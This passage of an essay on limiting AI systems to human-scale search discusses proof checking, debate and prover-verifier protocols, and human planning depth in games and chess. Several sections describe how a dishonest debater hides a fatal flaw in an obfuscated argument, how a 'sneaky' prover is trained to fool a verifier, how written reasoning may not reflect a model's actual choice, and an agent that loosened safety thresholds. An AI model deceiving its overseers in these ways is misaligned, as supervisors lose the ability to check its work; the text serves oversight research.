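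Limiting an AI to moves that people are likely to make can also exclude moves that they could check. For example, a queen sacrifice that forces mate in three may be too hard for nearly all club players to find, so a strict quantilizer over their moves would almost never play it. But most club players, once shown the move, can work through the replies and confirm that it wins.

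## Why checking an answer can be easier than finding it

Few players could find the queen sacrifice, but most could check it. Other results may also be easy to check even if finding them took an enormous search, and a computation that takes very little work may be impossible to follow. This is a general problem for human-scale limits, because the proposal depends on people being able to check a machine's results more easily when it has not searched much further than they would have.

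A person looking for the factors of 8051 can divide it by 2, 3, 5, 7 and so on through the primes, and will succeed on the 23rd attempt, with 83. Someone given the answer, 83 × 97, can confirm it with one multiplication. The gap grows quickly with the size of the number. RSA-2048, a 617-digit number set as a challenge to code-breakers, is the product of two primes that nobody has published. Multiplying two 309-digit numbers takes about 95,000 single-digit multiplications, so a person could check the factors on paper in a few weeks, however much computing it took to find them.

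In complexity theory, a certificate is information that makes an answer easy to check. A filled-in sudoku grid is a certificate that the puzzle has a solution, because anyone can check that each of the 27 rows, columns and boxes contains every digit once. The claim that a puzzle has no solution may have no short certificate, so a checker might have to rule out every way of filling the grid.

Quinlan's program built its unreadable decision tree in 34 seconds, which shows that a quick computation can be hard to follow. Arithmetic has an even smaller example. If a number n greater than 2 is prime, then dividing 2^(n−1) by n leaves a remainder of 1. For 8051 the remainder is 2274, which a computer can work out with twelve squarings and a few doublings. So 8051 is not prime, but the calculation doesn't give either of its factors, and someone who doesn't know the theorem wouldn't understand what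 the remainder shows.

The P versus NP question concerns how much harder finding a solution can be than checking it. P contains the problems that a computer can solve in a number of steps that grows no faster than some power of the problem's size. NP contains those whose solutions a computer can check that quickly. Nobody knows whether the two classes are the same. The objection to human-scale limits does not depend on the answer, because it requires only that checking solutions take little computation. If finding them also took little computation, a machine could achieve more within the limits, and the limits would hold it back less.

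### A proof from 10,000 agents

In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to one of the Millennium Prize Problems, which each carry a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. The problem concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. For roughly 90 years mathematicians had not known whether smooth motion in three dimensions can break down, and the proof shows that it can. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reports that the work took 10,000 AI agents, and The Straits Times' *OpenAI says it has cracked one of math’s ‘Millennium Problems’* (2026) reports that it took 88 hours. If every agent ran throughout, that equals about a century of continuous work by a single agent.

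People can check that the result is correct without retracing that century. OpenAI released a version of the proof in Lean alongside its announcement, *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026). Lean is a programming language in which each step of a proof must follow explicit rules, so a computer can check every step. Mathematicians still have to trust the checking program and confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem, but both tasks are small compared with finding the proof. A human-scale cap on search would probably have prevented the discovery, and it would not have made the result any more certain.

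Checking the proof is separate from understanding why the equations break down. A computer can confirm a million steps without giving anyone an idea to use on the next problem. OpenAI also published a written account for people to study, but The Straits Times reported that some mathematicians were excited while others worried that such systems could weaken human understanding. The Lean proof achieves verification, one of the three aims of human-scale AI, but it doesn't ensure that people learn from the result, and it wouldn't have helped anyone anticipate what the agents would find.

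### Debate with a judge who checks one step

Most tasks that people supervise have no formal statement for a program like Lean to check. A more general model is the interactive proof, which *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) traces to work by Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues in 1989. A powerful but untrusted prover makes a claim, and a weaker verifier asks questions before accepting or rejecting it. The system must be complete, meaning that an honest prover can get true claims accepted, and sound, meaning that no prover has more than a small chance of getting a false claim accepted.

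The best-known theorems about interactive proofs require a mathematically precise task. They can fail when the computation relies on a black box, such as a person's judgement of whether a contract clause is fair. Having two provers compete can avoid this problem.

Thompson's endgame shows how competition can make an answer easier to check. Suppose a program evaluates a position as a forced mate in 31 moves for the side with the queen. A full justification must cover every defence, and even with only two defences at each of 30 turns, there are about a billion lines. But if a second program chooses the defences, the judge only has to know the rules and follow one game. If the second program defends perfectly and is still mated within 31 moves, the evaluation is correct, even if the judge can't explain any of the moves.

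*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) extended this idea to any computation that a person could in principle check step by step. In the simplest version, debater A carries out the task and writes down every step. Debater B looks for a mistake and, if it finds one, names the step. The judge then examines only that step and the earlier entries it depends on. A wins if the step is correct, and B wins if it is not.

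For a task of T steps, an honest debater needs on the order of T log T steps, only a little more than doing the task alone would take, and it wins even if its opponent has unlimited computing power. The judge's time grows only with log T and the length of a single question, and the number of human judgements stays constant however long the task is. In an earlier form of debate, proposed by Irving and colleagues in 2018, an honest debater could need an exponential number of steps.

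*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026), a later paper on the same method, calculates how little a judge needs to read. It describes computations as circuits of simple logic gates. One debater writes down the output of every gate, and the other points to a gate that it says is wrong. For a circuit of about a billion gates, the judge reads 33 bits: 30 to locate the gate, one for its output and two for its inputs. The paper's theorem assumes all-powerful debaters and a judge who never makes a mistake.

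Real judges disagree with each other, so the 2023 paper also covers uncertain judgements. In its example, an AI reviews research on whether caffeine helps students learn, and leaves out a study because of a methodological flaw. Debater A predicts that three quarters of people would agree about the flaw. If debater B objects, human raters examine that one study, and A wins if the share who agree is close enough to its prediction.

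The number of judgements needed grows with K², where K measures how much the final answer can shift when individual judgements shift slightly. With the constants in the published protocol, K = 1 already requires about 20 million sampled judgements of the disputed step. This number does not grow with the length of the task, but a practical version would need far fewer judgements.

### Flaws that neither debater can find

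These guarantees depend on B being able to find A's mistake. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano tested debate with human debaters and judges on physics questions. They found that a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that the opponent could not locate, even when the opponent knew the conclusion was false. They called this the obfuscated arguments problem.

Suppose, for example, that a dishonest debater claims 8051 is prime and splits the claim into two parts: no prime below 50 divides it, and no prime from 50 to 89 divides it. The honest debater knows from the remainder test that one part must be false, but not which. For a four-digit number, a little division is enough to find out. For RSA-2048, the remainder test still takes a computer almost no time, but to find the false part, the honest debater would have to learn something about the factors, and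 repeating this for smaller and smaller ranges would reveal them.

Checking steps at random is unlikely to help a judge. If one step in a thousand is false, ten random checks have a 1 percent chance of finding it. An honest argument of the same length looks almost identical to the judge, because a dishonest opponent can claim that it contains a hidden error too. Barnes and Christiano concede that a judge might recognize the factoring argument as a trick, since finding factors is known to be hard. They found no similar clue in the physics arguments.

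They concluded that debate may only be able to verify arguments that are small relative to the computation used in training, or robust enough to survive a few errors. This gives some support to human-scale limits, because a system that reached its conclusion in a few dozen steps could write them all out, and a flaw would be hard to hide. But limiting the length of the argument would achieve this too, without restricting how much the system could search beforehand.

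*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes a newer form of debate in which the second debater no longer has to find the flaw. The first debater, the prover, splits a claim into parts, and the second, the estimator, gives the probability that each part is true. The prover must then pick an estimate that is wrong and say whether it is too high or too low. Suppose one part in ten is false, neither debater knows which, and the estimator gives each part a 90 percent chance of being true. A prover choosing blindly will probably pick a true part and earn only a small reward, because the estimate for that part is off by just ten percentage points. If the prover hides the flaw in the same way in the next round, the error shrinks to about one percentage point.

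The method rejects some correct arguments, because an honest prover can be sure of winning only if the argument is stable. An argument is stable if, when each part has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρε of being wrong, where ρ is fairly small. For example, if two thirds of studies find that a drug works, the majority verdict has a ρ of 4. An argument that fails whenever any one part fails has the worst possible ρ, equal to the number of parts. The first version of the paper defined stability incorrectly, which led to an error in its main theorem. Three of the authors corrected the error in a version dated July 2026.

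Even the corrected theorem guarantees very little reward in deep debates. An honest prover's expected reward is at least 1/ρ^(d+1) in a debate with d levels, which for ρ = 4 and ten levels is about one four-millionth. A reward that small could easily have no noticeable effect on training. The estimator's computation also grows exponentially with the number of parts each claim is split into, so that number must stay small.

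*How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) questions whether debate's assumptions are realistic, since debate needs two equally capable models, one of them truthful. The paper presents proofs that need only one prover, for tasks where a small share of wrong human judgements would not change the outcome. If at least 1 percent of the judgements must be wrong to produce a wrong outcome, a verifier who checks 300 at random has a 95 percent chance of finding an error when the outcome is wrong. The full protocols must also make sure that the prover asked the right questions. For tasks where a few wrong judgements can change the outcome, the paper cites a proof by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan that no such shortcut works in general, because the verifier may need to check every judgement.

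### Training a model to be checkable

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, tried a simpler arrangement on language models and tested the results on people. They used models from the GPT-4 family, now several generations old, and school mathematics problems with known answers. A large model, the prover, wrote solutions, and a much smaller one, the verifier, judged whether they were correct. In the main experiments, the verifier was trained with about a thousandth of the prover's compute.

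In OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), researchers first trained a prover only to get the right answer, as a comparison. It became accurate, but its solutions grew longer, solved each problem in several ways and eventually became largely unintelligible. People given 45 seconds per solution made nearly twice as many errors judging this prover's work as judging the less optimized solutions.

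The game had several rounds. In each, the researchers trained the verifier to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, then trained the prover in two roles. The prover earned rewards for convincing the verifier, with correct solutions in the helpful role and incorrect ones in the sneaky role. The sneaky solutions went into the verifier's training data for the next round, so the same trick was less likely to work twice. In one problem, a father is five times as old as Shawna, who is three times as old as three-year-old Aliya. A sneaky solution from a late round multiplied Aliya's age by five instead of three to get Shawna's, then did everything else correctly and made the father 75 instead of 45.

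After this training, people judged the helpful prover's solutions as accurately as they had judged the original model's, although the prover now solved many more problems. The main trial collected 15,983 judgements from 75 people. The training raised the model's accuracy only half as much as training for correctness alone had, a loss that Kirchner and colleagues call a "legibility tax". Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, put the accuracy at 60 percent after this training and 80 percent after training for correctness alone.

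The game did not work with every verifier. One with a ten-thousandth of the prover's compute made training unstable, and one as large as the prover did not become harder to fool. Kirchner and colleagues had not tuned those runs carefully, but they suspect that a verifier can be too weak to check anything. If so, the method might stop working for people once machines are far enough ahead of them. People also seemed to get worse at spotting the sneaky prover's errors as training went on, but that result comes from a pilot with ten people who saw the rounds in order over a month, so fatigue or practice may have affected it.

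A legible solution may not show how the model reached its answer. Kirchner and colleagues wanted people to be able to judge whether the answer was right, however the model had reached it. They suggested letting one model reason freely and training another to make the result readable. They also warned that direct pressure on a model's written reasoning might teach the model to hide its intentions.

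Kim and Lee tried this division of labour by training a solver only for accuracy, then training a translator to rewrite its solutions in a form that a small verifier could check, without changing the answers. The solver got 57.0 percent of test problems right and the translator 56.9 percent, while a prover trained in a version of the original game got 22.3 percent. This suggests that a system can search without a limit and still give checkable answers with almost no loss of accuracy. But Kim and Lee did not test whether people found the translations easier to check. They also note that the prover may have scored poorly partly because it could not reason before writing the proof.

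Hammond and Adam-Day (2024), in *Neural Interactive Proofs*, trained weak verifiers to question stronger provers, and tested the method on a toy graph problem and on validating code. Self-proving models, which *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* also discusses, must convince a fixed verifier of each answer they give. The verifier is sound against every possible prover, but the model's success rate in convincing it is only an average over typical questions. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that reasoning can be coherent from line to line and still skip a crucial step that only a strong model could fill in.

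### Strategies without a short certificate

Factoring, Lean proofs and school mathematics all deal with precisely stated problems that have definite answers, but many strategies do not. Even in chess, where a forced mate in three is easy to check, a quiet move that slightly improves a position may help only thirty moves later, and in different ways against each defence. There may be no short line of play that proves the move is good.

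Plans for a company or a city are even harder to check. A debate about such a plan could narrow the dispute to a single question, such as whether competitors will cut their prices next year, and the judge could still have no way to answer it. Many plans can also fail because of one wrong assumption, and spot checks and prover-estimator debate work worst on arguments that are fragile in this way.

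Barnes and Christiano add that experts are often justified in being 90 percent confident of something they could not prove to a layperson in a reasonable time. The experts' confidence may come from long experience rather than step-by-step reasoning. A trained network may have the same kind of knowledge, so even an honest model might have no argument for its plan that people could check.

A certificate also covers only the claim it was made for. In the power-grid example of Marklund and colleagues, the coding agent could easily prove from the records that outages had fallen. The danger came from the loosened safety thresholds, which that claim did not cover. Unlike a mathematical proof, a plan has side effects, and its supervisors have to know which ones to ask about.

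Human-scale limits are therefore most useful for strategies that lack a certificate, though the limits do not supply one. Even a four-step plan can depend on an estimate that nobody can verify. But a supervisor can go through a short plan in her head, imagine what might happen at each step, and object before anyone acts. This check is much weaker than a proof, and it works only if the plan is short enough for her to follow.

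## How far people plan ahead

It is hard to measure how many steps a supervisor can follow in her head, because nobody can watch another person plan. In 1946 the psychologist de Groot asked chess players to think aloud while choosing a move, and found no difference in how far ahead stronger and weaker players planned. The stronger players remembered positions better, and some psychologists concluded that experts win mainly by recognising patterns. Others cited experiments in which time pressure, or counting backwards during play, affected experts more than novices, which suggests that experts also search more deeply. Kuperwajs, Russek and colleagues (2026), in *Looking deeper into the algorithms underlying human planning*, review this dispute and report that there is still no step-by-step theory of how people plan in chess. The best measurements of how far people plan ahead come from smaller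 games.

### Four-in-a-row

*Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay* (van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues, 2023) used a relative of noughts and crosses in which two players take turns placing pieces on empty squares of a board with four rows and nine columns. The first to get four in a row wins. The rules take a minute to learn, but there are about 12 quadrillion positions in which play can continue.

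The researchers wrote a program that could imitate individual players. It estimates how good a position is by counting patterns, such as three pieces in a line with the fourth square free, and gives each pattern a weight. Then it builds a search tree. At each step it follows the line of play that currently looks best for both sides and adds the possible next moves at the end of that line. It prunes (discards) any move that scores too far below the best one and updates its earlier estimates by minimax. After each step it has a fixed chance of stopping. To reproduce human mistakes, it also leaves out some patterns at random, adds noise to its estimates and occasionally plays a random move.

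Ten numbers control the program, including the pattern weights, the pruning threshold and the chance of stopping. For each player, van Opheusden and colleagues fitted these numbers to make the player's actual moves as likely as possible. They then estimated the player's planning depth by running the fitted program on 5,482 positions from human games and averaging the length of the line it considered best for both sides. For most people, the estimate was four to six plies, or two to three moves by each side.

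The fitted program seems to capture something about how people think. In games between 40 participants, it correctly predicted the player's move in 41 percent of positions it had not been fitted to. The squares it searched resembled the squares that ten other players looked at, with a correlation of 0.54. It predicted how long people took over a move less well, with a correlation of 0.35.

Practice made people plan further ahead. Thirty participants played against the computer in five sessions, and their estimated planning depth rose by about a quarter of a ply per session, or one ply in total, even though they also played faster. They gained about 90 points on the Elo scale, a standard measure of playing strength. Van Opheusden and colleagues attribute 36 of those points to deeper planning and 46 to overlooking fewer patterns. Among 1,000 users of a mobile version, depth rose by about 0.9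 plies over 100 games. Practised players were also better at reconstructing the important patterns from memory, so they may plan further because they take in each position more quickly.

Extra time had a smaller effect. Another thirty people had 5, 10 or 20 seconds per move. Going from 5 seconds to 20 added about 0.6 plies to their planning depth, but they didn't play any better. The fitted program suggests that they overlooked more patterns when they had more time, which cancelled the benefit of searching further.

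The range of four to six plies is probably too high. Players reported looking less far ahead, and earlier studies had found lower numbers. The program's noise adds up along each line, so it plans the later moves only loosely. It also often keeps searching after its choice is settled, when a person would stop. The estimates fell when the researchers corrected for this. The link between depth and skill is more secure, because it held in all 22 versions of the program in which the researchers could test it, including one that searched every line to the same depth.

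People who are new to a game look less far ahead. In *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games*, Collins, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had 302 people play games they had never seen before, once each, against other beginners. The 40 games were variations on getting several pieces in a row. The study compared the players' 9,892 moves with the choices of three programs. One looked one ply ahead and judged how far each move advanced the player's own line or blocked the opponent's. Another searched about five plies deep with a more refined evaluation, much like van Opheusden's program, and the third moved at random. The one-ply program fitted the players' moves best in about 90 percent of the games, though deeper searches fitted about as well near the end of a game, when few squares were left.

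Even in simple games, a human-scale planning depth might be one ply for a beginner and perhaps five for someone with a few hours of practice.

### Few moves, well chosen

Capping a machine at five plies would not make it search like a person. After the first move in four-in-a-row there are 35 legal replies. With 35 choices at every ply, a program that tries everything to a depth of five covers

35^5 = 52,521,875 lines.

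(Squares fill up in four-in-a-row, so the true figure there is about 39 million. In chess the number of choices stays near 35 for much of the game.)

People examine very few of these lines. In *Adaptive search space pruning in complex strategic problems*, Amir, Tyomkin and Hart (2022) asked 915 people to find the winning move in positions from similar games, where one side could force a win within three to five moves. Participants could first try out moves for both sides on a practice board, which let the researchers record much of their search. A standard program that skips lines that cannot affect the result needed to examine between 49 and 97,098 positions, depending on the board. People tried between 21 and 40 moves, with hardly more on hard boards than on easy ones. Their success rate fell by only a factor of two or three as the boards got harder, while the program's work grew about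 2,000-fold.

The participants were paid online workers with a reason to hurry, and they may have considered moves they didn't click on. But even if they considered ten times as many moves as they clicked on, the total would be less than a hundred-thousandth of 52 million.

Amir and colleagues identified two ways people narrowed their search. Most scored squares by fairly sophisticated rules, such as giving extra credit to a square where two promising lines cross. They also tended to stay on lines that ran through their own last move, a habit that Amir and colleagues call a "shutter". The players who kept to those lines most strictly found the winning move 49 percent of the time, compared with 21 percent for those who kept to them least. However, the strictest players also more often overlooked moves that would have won for the opponent.

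The shutter also helped a program with little computation. Amir and colleagues trained a program that combined a neural network with Monte Carlo tree search and allowed it 50 simulations per move. From the positions in the experiment, it won 27 percent of its games without the shutter and 55 percent with it. When it started from an empty board, the shutter made no difference.

Other experiments have found a different kind of pruning, in which people tend to stop considering a line of play after a large loss, even when a larger gain would follow. This may be one reason so few players find a queen sacrifice that forces mate.

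*Deep imagination is a close to optimal policy for planning* (2021) examines how a planner with limited capacity should divide a fixed amount of search between breadth and depth. In large trees, it is usually best to try only a few options at each level and search deeply. Kuperwajs and colleagues note that a broad search does slightly better in poor environments or with very small search budgets.

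A cap on the number of lines would not reproduce human search either, because a program that tried only two moves at each ply could look 25 plies ahead within the same 52 million lines. Capping both width and depth gets closer, since two moves at each of five plies make only 32 lines. But much of a player's skill lies in picking the two moves, and a neural network could pick them using patterns that no person knows.

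If a program searched every line of play five plies deep, a person could follow any single line it showed her, but she could not confirm that it was the best of 52 million. The program would also find every five-ply trap, including the ones that people habitually miss, so its moves could surprise her. If it pruned its search as people do, she could probably anticipate its moves better, but it would share her blind spots and be a poor check on them.

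### Thinking as a cost

Other researchers have studied why people stop planning where they do. Thinking takes time and effort, so a sensible planner should continue only while the expected improvement in the decision justifies them. In *Optimizing the depth and the direction of prospective planning using information values*, Sezener, Dezfouli and Keramati (2019) study planners that simulate the future to a limited depth and then rely on habit, meaning the values they have learned from experience of similar situations. Looking further is worthwhile only if it might change what the planner does.

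A made-up example shows how this sets a depth. Suppose the first ply of planning improves a decision by 50 points, the second by 25, the third by 12.5, and so on. If each ply takes time worth 5 points, the planner should stop after four, because the fifth would add only 3.1. If time pressure doubles the value of that time to 10 points, it should stop after three. A machine that uses only 0.01 points' worth of time per ply, 500 times less than the first planner, should continue to thirteen.

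In this example, a limit of four plies suits the person because thinking takes her a lot of effort. That reason doesn't apply to a machine, so its designers would have to impose the limit or add a penalty for computation.

A planner cannot rely on habit in a new situation, because habit requires experience. *Planning to plan* (Kuperwajs and Ma, 2021) therefore treats how deeply to search as a separate decision, which the planner makes by Bayesian inference, updating its beliefs in light of evidence. The method is meant to work in complex, unfamiliar tasks where neither simple rules of thumb nor accumulated experience is enough.

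There is some evidence that people weigh the benefits of planning against the time and effort it takes. Kuperwajs and colleagues describe a study of more than 12 million games from Lichess, an online chess site. The researchers used a chess engine to estimate how much a deeper search would improve the choice of move in each position. Players spent longer on positions where planning helped more, and this tendency was greater among stronger players. A fixed cap on search depth would not capture this, because people look further ahead when doing so is more useful.

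### Inferring a person's budget

If people stop thinking at different points, we may be able to work out from someone's past actions how much thinking they usually do, and then predict what they will do next. Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023) developed a method for this in *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*. In MIT EECS's *To build a better AI helper, start by modeling the irrational behavior*, Jacob says that an AI assistant could use such predictions to step in when a person is about to make a mistake.

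Researchers usually model imperfect decisions by assuming that people choose at random but favour better options, with the same exponential weighting as in Ortega and Braun's theory. This model's weakness is that the probability of choosing an option depends only on how good it is, not on how hard it is to find. Suppose someone in a maze always prefers the orange exit to the blue one when both are visible, but heads for the blue one when the route to the orange exit is complicated. Limited search explains this change, whereas random error doesn't.

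Jacob and colleagues instead assume that the person runs a search and stops after some number of steps, b. The probability of an action is then

P(action) = Σ P(b) × P(action if the search stops after b steps).

The method adjusts the distribution P(b) until it makes the observed actions as likely as possible. This is computationally practical because its searches can stop at any point and still give an answer, so a single run of 100 steps also shows what the person would have done after 5 or 50 steps.

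The method was tested on three tasks, and the table gives the percentage of correct predictions. The rival models also adapt to the data, but by adjusting the amount of randomness or, in chess, how much the player trusts the search over a first impression.

| Task | What the budget counts | Fixed budget | Rival model | Inferred budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mazes | Steps of look-ahead | 16 | 20 | 44 |
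| Describing colours, players grouped by skill | Rounds of reasoning about the other player | 83.0 | 83.9 | 84.0 |
| Describing colours, rounds grouped by difficulty | The same | 83.0 | 83.5 | 82.7 |
| Chess, players grouped by rating | Positions searched | 43.6 | 43.8 | 44.2 |

The maze result, which looks best, came from five programs and is not evidence about people. The programs had budgets of 1 to 20 steps and chose their moves by the same kind of search that the method assumes. The result shows that the method can recover a budget when its assumptions are true.

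People played 46,994 rounds of the colour game, in which a speaker saw three colours and had to describe one so that a listener could pick it out. The budget is the number of times the speaker reasons about how the listener will interpret the words. Inferring it hardly improved the predictions, and when Jacob and colleagues grouped the rounds by difficulty, the inferred budget did worse than a model with no such reasoning, which scored 83.3 percent. The inferred budgets were more informative about the players. They suggested that the weakest players chose words only by their literal meaning, while stronger players sometimes allowed for how the listener would take them.

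In chess, the inferred search budgets rose with the player's rating, the opponent's rating and the time available. A network trained to imitate human moves predicted 42.1 percent of them without any search. Adding a search of fixed size raised accuracy to 43.6 percent, and inferring the budget raised it to 44.2 percent. Knowing how much a chess player thinks therefore adds little to knowing what players usually do in such positions, and more than half the moves remain unpredicted.

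### Would people find a machine with the same budget easy to follow?

All these models were built to explain or predict what people do, mostly in small games with fixed rules. To support a human-scale limit, we would need to know whether people can predict, check or learn from a machine that uses no more search and computation than they do.

A machine can search only a few moves ahead and still plan differently from a person. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*, had language models play four-in-a-row and reconstructed search trees from the written reasoning of 14 of them. Most were open models such as DeepSeek-R1, which newer systems have since overtaken. On average they looked 1.0 to 3.5 plies (single moves by either player) ahead, less than the four to six estimated for people, although the figures come from different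 methods. Models that won more often considered more first moves, whereas people improve by looking further ahead.

The models' choices also seemed not to depend on most of the look-ahead they wrote down. Chen and colleagues deleted parts of the reasoning of three models and had each model choose its move again. When they deleted everything about the chosen move, the choice changed in 32 to 60 percent of cases. When they put back only the passages about the move and its immediate consequences, the choice changed in less than 5 percent of cases, and restoring the deeper analysis made almost no further difference. Someone who read the full reasoning would have seen a deeper plan than the one the model acted on.

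Van Opheusden and colleagues came closer to testing how people perceive a machine limited to human-scale computation. They showed 30 people who knew four-in-a-row short videos of play, half from human games and half from the fitted program playing itself. The viewers told them apart only 55 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The program's play looked human, but the viewers didn't have to predict its next move or explain it.

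Collins and colleagues did ask people to predict moves, but those of other people. They showed 314 participants games between beginners, paused the video and asked where the player should move next. The one-ply program matched their answers best. The five-ply program matched them worse than random choice did, partly because it favoured a few strong moves that beginners find counterintuitive. The two programs also evaluated positions differently, so depth may not explain the whole gap. Still, a supervisor who is new to a task may find it hard to anticipate a machine that searches five plies deep, which is within the range measured for practised players.

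## Whether weakened game engines play like people

Once chess programs could beat everyone, playing against them became less fun and taught people less. Chess sites and hobbyists began to weaken the programs, usually by limiting how many plies ahead they could search. Such a limit may not make a program play more like a person. This is one case of what *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg, 2020) calls the attenuation problem. Designers can weaken most strong AI systems in some simple way, such as giving them less training data, less computing time or a shallower search. A weakened system that wins about as often as a person of a certain skill may still make quite different choices.

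Many chess players doubted that weakened programs played like people. One complaint, in *Neural Networks for Chess* (2022), is that a program will sacrifice a piece early and then play like a grandmaster for the rest of the game. Some of this may come from deliberate randomness instead of shallow search. Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, has settings for weaker play that sometimes make it choose an inferior move from its list of candidates. According to *Opening Rankings from Engine Self-Play Are Less Certain Than They Look* (2026), the program judges those candidates by a shallow search. *Mixture of Masters* (2026) says instead that the settings do not limit depth at all, so even at the weakest setting the program can work out a long line correctly and then play the wrong move. To isolate the effect of limiting search, researchers have to cap its depth without adding randomness.

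### Stockfish at fifteen depths

McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg used Lichess games to measure move-matching accuracy, the share of positions in which a program picks the move that the human player made. They sorted players into nine bands by rating, from 1100–1199 to 1900–1999, and drew 10,000 games from each band. The average Lichess rating was about 1525. They excluded each player's first five moves, because players often memorize openings, and any move made with less than 30 seconds on the player's clock. About 500,000 positions remained in each band.

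Limiting Stockfish's search depth did not make it imitate weaker players when McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg tested depths from 1 to 15 plies. The versions matched between 33 and 41 percent of human moves, and all of them, including the shallow ones, predicted strong players better than weak ones. Depth 15 had the highest accuracy, and the deepest versions did best at almost every skill level. The strongest version was therefore the best choice even for predicting a fairly weak player, although it plays far better than that player.

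Stockfish did worse at depth 5 than at depth 1. This counts somewhat against the idea of a human-scale cap, because people seem to plan about five plies ahead in four-in-a-row. The comparison is loose, since chess is a different game and Stockfish doesn't search every line to the set depth. It drops unpromising lines early and follows exchanges of pieces further. Depth 5 may have done worse because a single ply is enough to find obvious moves, such as recapturing a piece, while a five-ply search also finds tactics that most players miss.

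McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg also tested versions of a program whose training was cut short. Leela Chess Zero is an open-source program modelled on DeepMind's AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself and combines a neural network with Monte Carlo tree search. Leela begins by moving almost at random and becomes stronger than any human, so copies saved during training cover the whole range of strength. Some commentators had found AlphaZero's style more human than that of older programs. The best version of Leela matched more human moves than Stockfish did, up to 46 percent, but no version was much better at predicting one level of player than another. One mid-strength version matched 40 percent of moves whether the players were rated 1100, 1500 or 1900.

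The table shows the highest accuracy that selected versions reached in any band. It includes Maia, a program that McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg built to imitate people.

| Program | Highest accuracy | Band where it reached this |
|---|---|---|
| Stockfish, depth 1 | 39.1% | 1900 |
| Stockfish, depth 5 | 35.4% | 1900 |
| Stockfish, depth 9 | 39.8% | 1900 |
| Stockfish, depth 15 | 41.1% | 1900 |
| Leela, weakest version | 26.3% | 1100 |
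| Leela, middle version | 40.2% | 1400 |
| Leela, strongest version | 46.0% | 1900 |
| Maia, trained on 1100 players | 50.8% | 1200 |
| Maia, trained on 1500 players | 52.2% | 1700 |
| Maia, trained on 1900 players | 52.9% | 1900 |

### Training on human games

Maia uses the same kind of neural network as Leela, but it learned from games between people instead of self-play. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg trained nine versions, one for each rating band, on 12 million games each. Each version learns to predict the move that a person in its band would make, rather than the best move, as AlphaZero's policy network does. Maia also uses the previous 12 plies as input, which added about three percentage points to its accuracy.

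Within the nine bands, every version of Maia predicted human moves better than every version of Stockfish or Leela. Each version did best on players near the level it had trained on, and its accuracy fell gradually for players further from that level. Maia was also better than Leela at predicting large mistakes.

The versions of Maia trained on 1100 and 1900 players chose the same move in 65 percent of positions, while Stockfish at depths 1 and 15 agreed in only 45 percent. By this measure, weak and strong club players play more alike than shallow and deep searches do. Reducing an engine's depth therefore changes its play a great deal, but mostly not in the ways that separate weaker people from stronger ones.

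Maia predicts human moves without any search. When McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg added a Monte Carlo tree search of just ten rollouts, accuracy fell by 5 to 10 percentage points, and further rollouts made no difference. People do look ahead when they play chess, so the right kind of search ought to help predict their moves, even though this result alone might suggest that any explicit search makes a program less like a person.

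### A search that stays close to human moves

Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, got the opposite result by changing the settings of the search. (Jacob later led the work on inferring how much search people do.) In each position along a rollout, the program explores the move *a* with the highest value of

Q(a) + c × P(a) × √N / (1 + n(a)).

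Q(a) is the average result of the rollouts that included the move, and P(a) is the probability that the human-trained network assigns to it. N is the number of rollouts from that position, and n(a) is the number that included this move. The constant c sets the weight of the human probabilities. If c is very large, the program plays much as the network predicts a person would, and if c is close to zero, it plays whichever move the search rates highest. The earlier test of Maia used a standard engine's settings, which developers choose to win games.

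This search turns out to be close to Ortega and Braun's theory. Jacob and colleagues cite a proof by Grill and colleagues that the shares of rollouts given to each move approximate the distribution π that maximises

Σ π(a)Q(a) − λ KL(P‖π),

where λ is proportional to c/√N. Here the base distribution P is what people tend to play in the position, and λ is the price of departing from it. The KL divergence runs in the opposite direction from Ortega and Braun's, so the best distribution has a different form. Setting the derivative to zero gives

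π(a) = λP(a) / (α − Q(a)),

where α is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. Suppose there are two reasonable moves. People choose the first 60 percent of the time and the second 40 percent, but the search values the first at 0.5 and the second at 0.6. With λ = 1, the second move's probability rises only to 42 percent, so the program still expects the first. With λ = 0.1 it rises to 63 percent, and with λ = 0.01 to 94 percent.

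If c is fixed, λ shrinks as the number of rollouts N grows, and the program moves further from human play. Capping rollouts can therefore keep a program closer to human play, but only if it starts from human moves. Stockfish doesn't, and when it searches less, it relies more on its own evaluation of the position, which nobody designed to resemble a person's.

To test this, Jacob and colleagues added 50 rollouts per move to three versions of Maia and to a network they had trained on professional games of Go. The table gives the percentage of human moves that each program matched.

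| Players | No search | Search with the best c tested | Search with the smallest c tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess, rated 1100 | 51.1 | 51.3 | 47.4 |
| Chess, rated 1500 | 52.4 | 52.9 | 50.1 |
| Chess, rated 1900 | 53.2 | 54.3 | 52.4 |
| Go professionals | 57.8 | 58.5 | 57.1 |

The gains are small, but most are well above the sampling error of about 0.1 points. In chess, they grow with the players' rating, and the best c was smaller for the strongest group. Both findings fit the idea that stronger players calculate more and respond to smaller differences between moves. In the last column, where the pull towards human moves was too weak, search made every prediction worse.

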